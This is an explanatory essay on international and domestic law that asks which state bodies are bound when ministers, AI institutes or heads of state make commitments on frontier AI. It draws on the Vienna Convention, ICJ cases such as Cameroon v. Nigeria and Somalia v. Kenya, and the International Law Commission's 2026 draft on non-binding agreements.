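# Which state bodies are bound by international commitments on frontier AI

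## What does it mean for a state, and not only one of its bodies, to be bound?

International commitments on frontier AI are promises that states or their public bodies make to one another about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and about training and running them. Presidents and prime ministers make some of these promises, and ministries and AI institutes make others. AI institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The texts often don't specify which parts of the state must comply. A commitment may bind the whole state, including its army, courts and regional governments, or only the body whose official signed it. It may also bind nobody in law, whatever political weight it carries.

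The rules that decide between these outcomes, none of them written with AI in mind, come from the law of treaties, the law on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act, and domestic law on contracts and public bodies.

### One person abroad, many at home

In international law a state is a single legal person, which means it holds rights and duties as one entity. It can act only through people, and the law determines which of their acts count as acts of the state. For example, the law determines whether France has acted when a minister signs an agreement or a regulator shuts down a data centre. The people and bodies that make up the state's own structure are called its organs, and they include ministries, the army, courts, the legislature and regional governments.

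Domestic law usually divides the same state into many bodies. A city may own land and owe debts. A parliament may set up an agency with separate legal personality, meaning that the agency holds its own rights and debts and that its creditors have no automatic claim on the treasury. In some countries "the government" means only the head of state and the cabinet, and in some the police have a special status outside the executive. These divisions can decide a case in a national court, but they matter much less between states, because a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as its organ by denying it that label in a statute.

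Federal states are the hardest to treat as a single person, since their constitutions reserve some powers to provinces, cantons or member states. *Distribution of Powers Between Federal Government and Member Units*, a study of treaty-making from around 1970, nonetheless starts from the position that a federal state is one fully sovereign state in international law. It uses the American jurist Hyde's distinction between capacity and authority. The United States has complete capacity to contract with other states, and this capacity comes with nationhood. The federal government's authority to act for the nation is a function that a constitution can assign, divide or partly withhold. A lawyer who advises that an AI institute "cannot make treaties" is describing the institute's authority, which does not limit the state's capacity.

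The jurists Scelle and Potter argued in the 1930s that a state may not let its internal divisions limit, or at least seriously limit, what it does abroad. In their view, international law gives each state full treaty-making power, so a federal state cannot plead its own constitution as the reason it is unable to enter a treaty. *Distribution of Powers Between Federal Government and Member Units* accepts that the state has full power but rejects the conclusion. International law does not oblige states to ratify treaties, and the study found no court decision or diplomatic practice that required what Scelle and Potter argued for. The practice it found went against their view. In Canada the federal government could not itself carry out agreements in fields that belong to the provinces, and the federal governments of the United States, Switzerland and Australia, though legally free, used their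 treaty power with marked restraint.

According to the study, international law requires a state to perform the agreements its federal government has concluded, however the constitution distributes the powers needed to perform them. That is most of what it means for a commitment to bind the state. Internal divisions are a good reason not to join a treaty, but they don't excuse a state that has joined from performing it. A federal government that promised other states to license large training runs would owe them a working licensing system even if its constitution allowed only the provinces to issue licences. Negotiators know this is difficult for federal states, and sometimes add a federal clause that makes allowance for it.

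It is harder to treat a state as one person when its member units can conclude treaties. In 1944 the Soviet Union amended its constitution to let its member republics open diplomatic relations and conclude treaties, and Ukraine and Byelorussia then became members of the United Nations. Many observers disliked the precedent because it let a federal state multiply its votes by rewriting its own constitution. In 1965 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, discussed whether a member unit that concludes an agreement acts as an organ of the federal state or in its own right. Kelsen, Fitzmaurice and Waldock were among those who held that such a unit has only the powers its constitution gives it and uses them as a federal organ. Others, including Verdross and Reuter, thought that besides constitutional authority the unit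 needs effective power to make agreements, and that other subjects of international law have to recognise it as one of them. A province that signs a treaty commits the federal state on the first view, but may commit itself on the second.

### Party, breach and payment

"Who is bound?" runs together three questions that lawyers answer with different rules.

One question is who has the authority to make the state a party by signing or speaking for it. A state can settle this in advance by issuing full powers, a document that authorises a named person to negotiate or sign a treaty for it. Relatively few officials have such authority.

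Another question is whose conduct can breach the commitment. Many more people can breach a commitment than can make one. A soldier, for example, can violate a treaty without having the power to conclude one. Attribution is the legal step by which the conduct of a person or body counts as conduct of the state, and it does not depend on whether that person or body was involved in the signing.

The distinction also affects who can be sued or made to pay. Under a treaty, the injured state brings its claim against the other state as a whole. Under a contract, the creditor can normally claim only against the legal person that made the contract, which may be an agency or a state-owned company with little money. A creditor that tries to sue the state itself in a foreign court faces state immunity, which limits when one state or its property can be subject to another state's courts.

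Suppose the foreign minister of a federal state signs a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into large data centres, and the state ratifies it. A provincial government that took no part in the negotiations then turns the inspectors away. The province's refusal puts the federal state in breach. The claim is against the federal state, which may have to pay out of national funds for something its foreign minister opposed. If the inspectors instead came under a contract with the state-owned company that runs the data centre, and the company locked them out, ordinarily only the company would owe damages, not the national treasury.

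### Four kinds of commitment

The answer depends heavily on what kind of commitment a state or its agency has made. In a talk that the University of Oxford published, the rapporteur who drafted the Inter-American Juridical Committee's guidelines on binding and non-binding agreements defines an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. A declaration by one state is not an agreement under this definition, because it lacks mutual consent. Nor is what diplomats call a deliverable, a paper that officials produce to show that they have met, because it contains no commitment. Much of what international meetings produce may be deliverables, and the question of who must comply with them does not arise.

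A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that is governed by international law and meant to be legally binding. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty on the subject, a document's title doesn't affect whether it is a treaty, so a "memorandum" can be one. It also doesn't matter much whether the document names the state or its government. The rapporteur saw no real difference between an agreement of the United States of America and one of the government of the United States.

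**Non-binding agreement.** States and their bodies also make written agreements that create no rights or obligations under international law. The reasons for keeping them are moral, because promises should be kept, or political, because a state that breaks its word damages its reputation. Every state that the rapporteur heard from accepts this category.

The International Law Commission took up the topic of non-legally binding international agreements in 2023 and provisionally adopted a definition in 2026. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) sets out the wording alongside the earlier proposals. The definition covers written agreements between states, between states and international organisations, or between such organisations, which "as such" have no binding legal effects "under international law". Both quoted phrases are deliberate. The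 chair of the drafting committee explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) that such an agreement may still have indirect legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how states interpret an existing treaty, and may have binding effects in a participant's domestic law. The committee also wrote "participants" instead of "parties", the usual term in treaty law, to distinguish these agreements from treaties.

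The important part for AI institutes is a paragraph that extends the definition to agreements by organs of the government, territorial units, and agencies or instrumentalities of the state. The Commission's members argued over its scope. One argument for covering only central authorities was that theirs are the agreements people could mistake for treaties. Santalova reports that the members from Romania and the United Kingdom worried that agreements by administrative and local authorities might have legal implications of a different nature. The wider version was adopted because agreements by such authorities are so common. Town-twinning arrangements are the standard example. According to Fife, the committee dropped the phrase "sub-State authorities" because readers might think it covered only territorial subdivisions and not ministries. It also left out "other entities", which might have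 covered private bodies. A memorandum between two AI institutes would therefore seem to fall within the definition, while a laboratory's promise to a government would not.

The paragraph classes the institute's memorandum with agreements "between States", but this does not settle whether it is an agreement of the state, because international law has no need to identify who is bound by a text that creates no obligations. The committee also declined to require that bodies sign in accordance with domestic law, because many states have no rules on the matter and some bodies sign without any authorisation. The draft is not law, and its declared purpose is to clarify. Although the International Law Commission (2026) adopted its report for the session on 30 July, work on how to tell binding from non-binding texts continues next year.

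A state can also commit itself through a **unilateral promise**, a public declaration that it will or will not do something. No other state has to accept the declaration or give anything in return. Its legal force depends on the context and on whether the state meant to bind itself. Many official statements are only policy.

A **contract** is an agreement that binds under the domestic law of one or more states, or under a body of non-state commercial rules that the parties choose. Public bodies routinely sign contracts, including for computing power. States can also contract with each other, and the rapporteur found that some do, mostly to buy and sell military equipment or for activities in outer space. The law that governs the contract determines which bodies have the capacity to make it, and the law under which a public body exists may narrow that capacity further.

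An agreement's title is a poor guide to its legal effect. Some ministries reserve "agreement" for treaties and call everything else an "arrangement", while others use "agreement" for both. An agreement that a ministry or agency concludes in its own name with a foreign counterpart is usually called an "inter-agency agreement", which identifies who signed it but not its legal type. When the Inter-American rapporteur asked states what their institutions could conclude, some answered treaties, some contracts, some only political commitments, and some all of these. Two agencies can therefore sign the same text with different understandings of its legal effect, and the guidelines came about partly because foreign ministries kept encountering this problem.

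### A notification case

The following facts are invented, but the arrangement is a plausible one.

The AI institute of state A and the digital ministry of state B sign a memorandum under which each is to notify the other within 48 hours when a model shows a dangerous capability on an agreed list. State A's defence ministry then funds a training run at a private laboratory. During the run the model shows one of the listed capabilities, and nobody notifies state B within 48 hours.

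The institute made the promise, but it neither funded nor carried out the run. The defence ministry paid for the run but had signed nothing. The laboratory trained the model and is not part of the state. State B will want to know whether the institute's signature legally committed state A, only the institute, or no one. It will also want to know whether the silence of the ministry or of the laboratory can count as a breach by state A, and against whom, if anyone, it has a claim. The answers will depend largely on the wording of the memorandum and on who had authority to sign it.

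## Who can commit a state by signing or speaking for it?

An official's signature commits a state only if international law treats that official as acting for the state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, sets out who can consent for a state. International judges also apply its rules on this as customary law, so the rules also cover states that never joined the convention, such as the United States. Whether the text was meant to bind anyone is a separate question that depends on its wording and the circumstances.

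### Full powers, and the officials who need none

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an official normally shows authority to act for a state by producing full powers, a document issued by the state's competent authority. Full powers can be limited to certain acts, such as negotiating a text, adopting it, or expressing the state's consent to be bound. A technology minister could therefore hold full powers to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI but not to bind the state by signing it.

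An official can commit a state without a document granting full powers if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that they meant to treat the official as the state's representative. If two governments have for years let their digital ministers sign binding agreements with each other without asking for this document, the next such signature probably commits the minister's state.

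Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can take any step in concluding a treaty without full powers, by virtue of their office. Some other officials have a narrower power that comes with their post. According to the copy of the convention on Wikisource, an ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host state, and a delegate accredited to an international conference can adopt the text of a treaty there. Adopting a text fixes its wording but doesn't make anyone a party, so a delegate who agrees to the final wording of an AI treaty at a summit has not committed the state to it. Technology and commerce ministers and the heads of AI institutes have neither power by virtue of their office.

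Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. Suppose the head of an AI institute, without full powers, signs a treaty on inspecting data centres, and nothing in past practice suggests that the institute speaks for the state. The other states cannot hold the state to the treaty. If the foreign minister later writes to accept it, the treaty binds the state as though an authorised person had signed. The state may also confirm the signature by its conduct, for instance by sending its own inspectors abroad under the treaty and admitting foreign ones.

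A state that relies on Article 8 only has to show that the signatory lacked authority under international law. Its position is much weaker if the signatory had that authority and broke only a domestic rule.

### When a signature breaks domestic law

A constitution may require parliament to approve treaties, or the cabinet to authorise them. Under Article 46, a state generally cannot escape a treaty on the ground that its official ignored such a rule. It can only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and following normal practice.

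Article 47 applies to restrictions on a particular representative's authority. A cabinet might give its technology minister full powers to sign an AI treaty but instruct her to sign only if the treaty exempts military models. If she signs a treaty without the exemption, the state is still a party. It can rely on the restriction only if it notified the other negotiating states of it before she gave the state's consent.

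Article 46 is hard to satisfy, as Nigeria found in a dispute with Cameroon. The two countries' heads of state held personal meetings to settle their maritime boundary, and on 1 June 1975 they signed the Maroua Declaration, which extended an earlier line. Nigeria later denied that the declaration was binding. The International Court of Justice (2002), the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to decide whether the signature of Nigeria's former head of state had fixed that part of the boundary.

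Nigeria argued that its constitution at the time required the Supreme Military Council to carry out or approve executive acts, and that the Council had never ratified the declaration. In its view, Cameroon should have known this, because states normally follow constitutional developments in neighbouring countries, and limits on the power to make treaties are among the most important. Nigeria also relied on an August 1974 letter in which its head of state told Cameroon's that the views of a joint expert commission were subject to both governments' agreement. It also argued that Article 7 established only that a head of state represents the state, not how far his powers extended.

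The Court rejected these arguments. States may conclude a treaty that takes effect on signature, without ratification, and the two leaders had done so. The Court agreed with Nigeria that rules about who may sign treaties are constitutional and of fundamental importance. But it held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, particularly because heads of state need no full powers. States have no general duty to keep track of each other's legislative and constitutional changes.

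The Court did not regard the letter as a specific warning that the Nigerian leader's signature would be insufficient. The letter concerned a different meeting, and in its next paragraph he had said he believed the two men could reach an acceptable decision together. Nigeria's conduct also counted against it. The two states had corrected an error in the declaration in July 1975, and this correction implied that they considered it valid. Nigeria did not claim to have contested the declaration before 1977. One judge dissented from this reasoning and did not regard the declaration as a treaty.

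Under the Court's test, a state must properly publicize a constitutional limit to make it manifest, but the words "at least" leave open whether publicity is sufficient. The Court also did not explain what proper publicity involves. Publishing the constitution might be enough, or a state might have to draw its treaty partners' attention to the relevant clause.

### A memorandum that parliament rejected

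Other states can rely most easily on commitments made by heads of state. A planning minister has no automatic authority to commit a state, and one such minister's signature was at issue in a case between Somalia and Kenya.

On 7 April 2009, Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's minister for national planning and international co-operation signed a memorandum. Each state agreed not to object to the other's submissions to the United Nations commission that makes recommendations on the outer limits of the continental shelf. Somalia's transitional parliament debated the memorandum and rejected it on 1 August. When Somalia later took Kenya to the International Court of Justice over their maritime boundary, Kenya argued that the two states had agreed in the memorandum to settle the boundary in another way. In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the Court first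 considered whether the memorandum was a treaty in force.

Somalia had a serious constitutional objection, because its transitional charter gave the president authority to sign binding agreements only if parliament later ratified them, and parliament had refused. In a 2014 letter to the United Nations Secretary-General, Somalia's foreign minister had also argued that the planning minister had not produced appropriate documents, that Somalia did not customarily let this minister make binding agreements on such matters, and that the Kenyans had been told at the signing that ratification would be necessary.

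The Court started from the rule that a head of government represents the state by virtue of the office and can authorise other officials to act for it. Somalia's prime minister had signed full powers for the planning minister the day before the signing, and the memorandum recorded that both countries' ministers had their governments' authority. A Norwegian diplomat who had helped draft the memorandum had told Kenya by email that Somalia's president approved the signing. The Court was satisfied that the planning minister had properly represented Somalia.

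The Court decided the question of ratification from the wording of the documents. The memorandum entered into force on signature under its final paragraph, and the full powers contained no condition about parliament. The Court found no evidence that anyone had orally warned the Kenyans that ratification was needed, and such a warning would have contradicted the text anyway. It concluded that the minister's signature expressed Somalia's consent to be bound.

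The parliamentary vote did not change this. The Court saw no reason to suppose that Kenya knew the signature might be insufficient under Somali law. It also applied Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state that knows the relevant facts can lose its right to challenge a treaty if its conduct shows that it accepts the treaty as valid. Somalia's prime minister wrote to the Secretary-General on 19 August 2009, after the vote, without questioning the memorandum. Somalia expressed doubts only from March 2010, and never notified Kenya directly of any defect in its consent. Chan (2018), in *The ICJ's Judgement in Somalia v. Kenya*, puts this late protest first among the Court's reasons. But the Court had already found valid consent in the full powers and the clause on entry into force, and used Somalia's delay as further support.

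The ruling is a somewhat weaker precedent on Article 46 than the one against Nigeria, because Somalia did not expressly ask the Court to treat the memorandum as invalid. Somalia mainly argued that the memorandum would not block the case even if it was binding, and the Court agreed. It found that the memorandum was a binding treaty but did not contain the agreement Kenya needed to use another method of settling the dispute, so the case went ahead.

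An AI memorandum could bind a state in the same way. If a prime minister gives the technology minister full powers, and the two states sign a memorandum that is meant to bind and takes effect on signature, the state is a party from that day. A parliamentary vote against the memorandum four months later would probably not release the state.

### Promises made by one state alone

The International Law Commission (2006) adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral promises, drawing heavily on court judgments. The principles are not a treaty. They cover formal declarations that a state makes intending to create obligations under international law, but not the many less formal ways in which a state's behaviour may have legal effects.

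Courts have long accepted that a minister's spoken words can bind a state. In 1919 Denmark asked Norway not to oppose its claim to the whole of Greenland. Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that his government would make no difficulties over the question. Norway nevertheless proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In its 1933 judgment in *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland*, the court held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because he had given it as foreign minister on his government's behalf, in reply to a foreign diplomat, and on a matter within his responsibilities.

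The International Law Commission acknowledges that lawyers still disagree about whether the Ihlen declaration was a unilateral promise. Ihlen was answering a request while the two states were negotiating over their interests, so one could also see the exchange as an informal agreement. Either way, he needed neither full powers nor a written text to commit Norway.

The *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974 gave much clearer support for treating promises to the world at large as binding. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, French leaders announced that the tests would end. They did so in a communiqué from the president's office, a diplomatic note, a presidential letter, a press conference and a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. The International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France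 to stop. Since this was what the two countries wanted, the Court found that it had nothing left to decide.

The Court treated the president's statements and those of ministers acting under his authority, including one by the defence minister in October 1974, as a single undertaking by France. As the International Law Commission points out, a series of declarations can therefore bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. The deciding factor was whether France intended to bind itself, which the Court judged from the content of the statements and the circumstances in which its leaders made them. Whether the statements were oral or written made no difference.

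The Court also said that a statement creates an obligation only if it is clear and specific, and that judges should interpret it narrowly when it limits a state's freedom of action. In a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court called for particular caution with statements that have no specific addressee.

This left open whether a minister with no general role in foreign affairs could also bind the state. The issue arose when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda, relying on the article of the Genocide Convention that gives the Court jurisdiction. Rwanda had made a reservation, a statement that the article would not apply to it, but Congo argued that Rwanda had withdrawn the reservation or promised to. Congo's evidence included a March 2005 speech to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, in which Rwanda's justice minister said that past reservations "not yet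 withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Rwanda replied that a justice minister, unlike a foreign minister or head of government, had no automatic authority to bind it.

In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice rejected Rwanda's argument that a justice minister could not, by virtue of her office, bind the state. It observed that states increasingly authorise representatives in specific fields to bind them by statements on matters within those fields. This may be true of ministers with technical portfolios "and even of certain officials". Human rights fell within a justice minister's field, so the Court could not rule out that she might bind Rwanda in some circumstances.

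Congo nonetheless lost on this point because the speech was too vague. The minister did not name the reservation or the Genocide Convention, and the treaties she mentioned dealt with subjects as different as corruption and the environment. She gave no precise time for the withdrawals and was speaking as part of a general presentation of human rights policy. The Court concluded that the statement was at most a very general declaration of intent.

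Congo had also relied on a 1995 decree that withdrew all Rwanda's treaty reservations. The president had adopted it, and the official journal had published it. The Court held that the decree had no effect towards other states because Rwanda had never notified them of the withdrawal. The holding concerns reservations, for which treaty law requires notice, but it suggests that not every domestic measure is also an international commitment. A president who orders AI laboratories to report dangerous capabilities changes domestic law but does not necessarily promise other states that the order will stay in force.

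The International Law Commission adopted its principles six months after this judgment and followed it closely. Under the principles, a declaration binds the state only if it comes from an authority with the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power by virtue of their functions. Other representatives may have it in areas within their competence, so holding a relevant portfolio does not by itself prove authority.

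### A minister, an institute head and a public promise

Suppose a technology minister announces at an AI summit, "From 1 January my country will notify every other state within 48 hours if a model trained on our territory shows a capability on the agreed list." The minister has no full powers, and the other delegations sign nothing.

This is far more specific than the Rwandan speech, since the minister has identified the conduct, the starting date, the deadline and the states that will benefit. If her ministry is responsible for AI policy and represents the country in AI negotiations, a court could well find that she had authority to make the promise. Other states would have a stronger case if the cabinet had approved the speech, if the foreign ministry had sent it to them in a diplomatic note, or if the prime minister had repeated it. The statements might then form a single commitment, as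 in *Nuclear Tests*, and the minister's authority would matter less.

Case law gives little support to the claim that a technology minister can bind her state on her own. In *Armed Activities* the Court accepted that a technical minister might be able to bind a state, but it found that the Rwandan minister's statement had not done so, for reasons other than the minister's capacity. The defence minister's statement in *Nuclear Tests* was one of several and followed the president's own. Where the International Law Commission cites a declaration as creating obligations and nobody disputed the speaker's capacity, the speaker was a head of state, head of government or foreign minister.

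A minister's portfolio limits what she can promise. A commerce minister who controls the export of advanced chips could plausibly commit the state to licensing exports on published terms. It would be harder to argue that she could promise that the army will not train certain models, since military policy is outside her portfolio. A court that interprets the promise narrowly might read general words such as "all models trained in our country" as excluding classified military work.

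If the minister had instead announced that her country "will work with partners towards the timely sharing of information on AI risks", her authority would hardly matter, because the sentence contains no definite obligation. Even a president who said it would probably not bind the state. The International Law Commission gives the example of statements that the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council made in April 1995 to states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the commitments were binding, and the Commission thought that the content of the statements justified the doubts.

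The head of an AI institute is in a weaker position than a minister to commit the state. The phrase "certain officials" in *Armed Activities* could include such a person, but the state must have given her the authority, and technical expertise is not enough. A law that lets the institute make commitments to foreign governments or a public mandate from the foreign minister would be good evidence of that authority. Without something like this, an institute head who promises that her country will halt all training above a certain scale is probably stating a hope or a policy, and other states would be unwise to rely on it. She is more credible when she promises something the institute itself does, such as sharing its test results, but even then she may only be describing the institute's plans, not making a promise for the state.

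Once a declaration binds the state, a later government cannot withdraw it arbitrarily. Under the Commission's principles, whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A minister who expects AI capabilities to change quickly would do well to give the promise an end date or state when it can be reviewed. Otherwise her successors may have to argue that the technology has changed so much that the promise should lapse. The Commission drew on the treaty rule on changed circumstances, which has strict limits.

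### Parliaments and reliance on appearances

These rules let ministers commit a country to something its parliament has never approved or has voted against. Somalia's charter required parliament to ratify the memorandum, and parliament refused, but the memorandum was still binding. A prime minister who expects to lose a vote on foreign inspections of data centres might be tempted to sign a text that takes effect at once. A public promise can be even easier to make, because it requires no negotiation and no document that a legislature could ask to see.

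The reply is that other states have to be able to rely on an official's apparent authority. Kenya was dealing with a Somali minister who had full powers, and the text took effect on signature. If Kenya also had to work out whether Somali law required another step, it would need to interpret a foreign constitution, possibly against the advice of Somalia's own government. A state could also keep the benefits of a treaty for years and then raise a constitutional objection when compliance became burdensome. The state whose official exceeded domestic limits is better placed than the other state to prevent the problem.

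A state that wants to avoid being bound by an official's signature alone can insist on a clause that requires ratification, or write the requirement into the full powers. It can also publicise its constitutional limits and notify its partners of any restriction on a particular negotiator. If an official has already signed in breach of domestic law, the state can protest promptly and directly to the other party. According to the Court's findings, Somalia did none of this in time.

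This answers the state's complaint better than it answers parliament's. The executive normally drafts the clauses, issues the full powers and writes to foreign governments. In Somalia, parliament rejected the memorandum within four months, but the prime minister's next letter to the United Nations did not challenge its validity, and the Court counted that omission against the state as a whole. A parliament that opposes an agreement can therefore lose because the ministers who wanted it do not object.

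Greater publicity may help, though the two judgments leave it unclear how much. The ruling against Nigeria suggests that a limit on the power to sign must at least be properly publicised. In the Somali case, the transitional charter required ratification, but the International Court of Justice did not examine how widely Somalia had publicised the charter. It relied on the lack of any reason to think that Kenya knew of the problem. A parliament that wants to protect its role in AI agreements should not assume that a constitutional clause will be enough. It would be safer to require the foreign ministry to tell other governments, before talks begin, that no signature binds the state until parliament has approved the text.

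The danger is smaller for unilateral promises, because courts require clear terms and interpret them narrowly. Under *Nuclear Tests* and the International Law Commission's principles, states have no general freedom to make statements without fear of legal commitments, although a 2006 report to the Commission records the view that they should. But an official can usually avoid a commitment by making clear that the statement describes current policy and creates no legal obligation.

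A commitment that is void under domestic law may still bind the state internationally. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Colombian law later treated the note as void because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission records that the Colombian authorities have not challenged its validity internationally. A domestic court might likewise strike down a foreign minister's promise on AI inspections, leaving the government with an international obligation that it has no domestic power to perform.

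## When does a signed text create a legal obligation?

An official with authority to commit the state may still sign a text that creates no legal obligations.

Lawyers use two tests to decide whether a signed text is binding. Under the intention test, it is binding if the states meant to create rights and obligations under international law. The objective test depends on what they wrote and in what circumstances. If they recorded definite commitments, the text is a treaty under this test, even if a signatory later says he meant something less.

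The two tests usually give the same answer, because a judge has to infer a government's intention from the words and the circumstances. Their answers can differ when a signatory disowns the text, when the two sides understood it differently, or when its clauses conflict.

### Minutes that were a treaty and a convention that was not

The best-known case on the objective test is *Qatar v. Bahrain*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1994. Saudi Arabia had been mediating the two states' dispute over islands, shoals and a maritime boundary. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a settlement, after which the parties could take the dispute to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991.

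Bahrain replied that the minutes recorded only a political understanding. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was committing Bahrain to a legally binding agreement. He added that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory needed legislation to take effect.

The Court held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some of which applied immediately, rather than only summarising a discussion. It found it unnecessary to consider what either minister had intended, since Bahrain's minister had signed a text of this kind and could not later claim to have joined only a political understanding. Bahrain also argued that Qatar had not seen the minutes as a treaty either, because it had not followed its own constitutional procedure for treaties. The Court saw no evidence that Qatar had held this view, and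 added that the actual terms of the minutes would prevail even if it had.

The Court's decision to hold Bahrain to the minutes is defensible, even though treaties rest on consent and Bahrain's minister may sincerely not have consented. Qatar had no means of knowing what he privately thought, and he could have asked for a sentence in the minutes denying them legal force. Ministers at a meeting on frontier AI could also bind their states without meaning to. If they sign minutes recording that state A will admit foreign inspectors to its data centres from March, state A may have accepted a legal duty to admit them.

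The International Court of Justice does not treat every signed text as a treaty. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) and *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), it found that the texts created no legal obligation. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, points out that in both cases the Court took care to preserve the role those texts played between the states.

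The Court returned to the question in May 2025, in a case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. Gabon relied on a document called the Bata Convention, which it said the two presidents had signed in 1974 to settle their boundaries. Gabon had produced the document only in 2003, and had no original. The Court held that it was not a treaty with the force of law between the two states. After 1974 they had not acted as if they had a boundary treaty. The title "Convention" did not settle the document's legal status, as "Minutes" had not for the Doha text, which was a treaty.

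In the 2025 judgment, the court considered the terms of the document, its context and the parties' later practice. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, accepts in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* that later practice matters but doubts that it can turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty. He thinks that states which behave as if they were bound may instead create a new obligation, separate from the original text. He also warns that in countries where the constitution requires the legislature to approve treaties, a government could avoid seeking approval by signing a non-binding text and letting practice make it binding.

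### What the International Law Commission has drafted

The Commission is trying to state the test in general terms. A special rapporteur, the French jurist Mathias Forteau, leads the work. In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions.

Draft conclusion 1 limits the project to providing "elements of clarification". According to Fife, the drafting committee rejected "clear guidance" and chose this phrase because it is not prescriptive. Many governments value the flexibility of non-binding agreements and did not want the Commission to regulate them. The special rapporteur had also proposed a paragraph stating that the project would not affect the binding force of treaties. Santalova reports that members from the United Kingdom and Romania objected to it because stating something so obvious might suggest that the Commission doubted it. The committee dropped the paragraph.

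Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the participants intended to be bound. They may state their intention expressly. If they don't, a reader can establish it from a set of elements, which must be assessed together, case by case. An agreement's label alone is not enough to decide whether it is binding. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled that Somalia's memorandum with Kenya was a treaty.

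The draft adopts the intention test but relies on much the same evidence as the objective test. A member from Sierra Leone stressed that the elements are only means of finding intention, not additional criteria. The draft would probably do little to help Bahrain's foreign minister, since a reader would still infer his state's intention from the minutes he signed.

It is harder to decide whether a text is binding when the two sides understood it differently. The committee changed "any intention" to "an intention" to make clear that it meant a single, common intention. It also acknowledged that a common intention might sometimes be impossible to establish. Read literally, draft conclusion 4 would then make the text non-binding, but a judge applying *Qatar v. Bahrain* might enforce what the words appear to promise. Two members raised the problem that intentions can change over time, and the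 committee noted that a state that joins later may not share the original participants' intentions.

Draft conclusion 5 deals with the clause that officials use most often to avoid an obligation, an express statement that the agreement is not legally binding under international law. Such a statement is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. The special rapporteur had proposed "sufficient" and had also applied the rule to statements that a text is binding, but the adopted version covers only statements that it is not.

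The word "normally" allows for agreements that contradict themselves. Two governments might write that their memorandum is not legally binding but later in the text require arbitration of any dispute about it. Some members worried that an unqualified rule would leave states free to write binding duties and disclaim them in a single sentence. They also pointed out that the people who draft such agreements are often not lawyers. Oyarzábal disagreed. He saw no reason to doubt an intention that the parties have stated, and he thought that allowing other evidence to override it weakens the main benefit of stating it.

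The members also disagreed about whether the clause creates a presumption, meaning that a reader must treat the text as non-binding unless someone proves otherwise. Some thought it did. Others replied that a presumption would conflict with draft conclusion 4, which requires readers to weigh all the elements together, and some disliked presumptions in general. The committee left the word out of the draft and asked for a commentary explaining both the absence of a presumption and the considerable weight of the clause. This may make little practical difference, because someone who wants to enforce a text containing such a clause will need strong contrary evidence under either approach. The members agreed more widely that the lack of such a clause does not make a text binding.

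The draft still has no list of the elements that show intention. The special rapporteur is due to propose one in 2027, and members expect it to be indicative, not exhaustive. Oyarzábal complained about the delay because the rapporteur's third report already contained material for a list. Members disagree about how far to build on the Gabon judgment. Three, including Fife, urged caution because the main issue in that case was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft of one. Two governments that exchange a finished AI memorandum are in a different position.

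The committee left other difficult points to the commentaries, including what happens when participants disagree about whether a document is binding. Governments can respond to the 2026 draft at the autumn session of the Sixth Committee, the legal committee of the United Nations General Assembly. About 50 delegations spoke on the topic in the Sixth Committee in October 2024.

### Rwanda, the United Kingdom and two diplomatic notes

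In May 2026, while the Commission was debating the draft, an arbitral tribunal in The Hague decided a dispute that depended on whether an exchange of notes was binding. Rwanda had sued the United Kingdom over money promised under a scheme to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) describes the documents in enough detail to show how the two governments moved in and out of legal obligation on the same subject.

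The United Kingdom and Rwanda began the scheme in April 2022 with a memorandum of understanding that was not binding in international law. On the same day they exchanged notes verbales, which are formal diplomatic notes, on how much the United Kingdom would pay. They stated in this finance arrangement that it had no legal force under British law, Rwandan law "or any other law including international law".

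In November 2023 the British Supreme Court ruled the removal policy unlawful. Britain and Rwanda then replaced the memorandum with a treaty, the Asylum Partnership Agreement, and needed new finance notes. The draft notes again contained the paragraph denying them legal force. Rwanda asked to revisit that paragraph because the notes would now implement a treaty and it wanted to be able to enforce the payment schedule. The final notes of 20 and 21 June 2024 omitted the paragraph and referred disputes to the treaty's procedure, which had arbitration as its final step. The 2022 arrangement had provided only for consultation.

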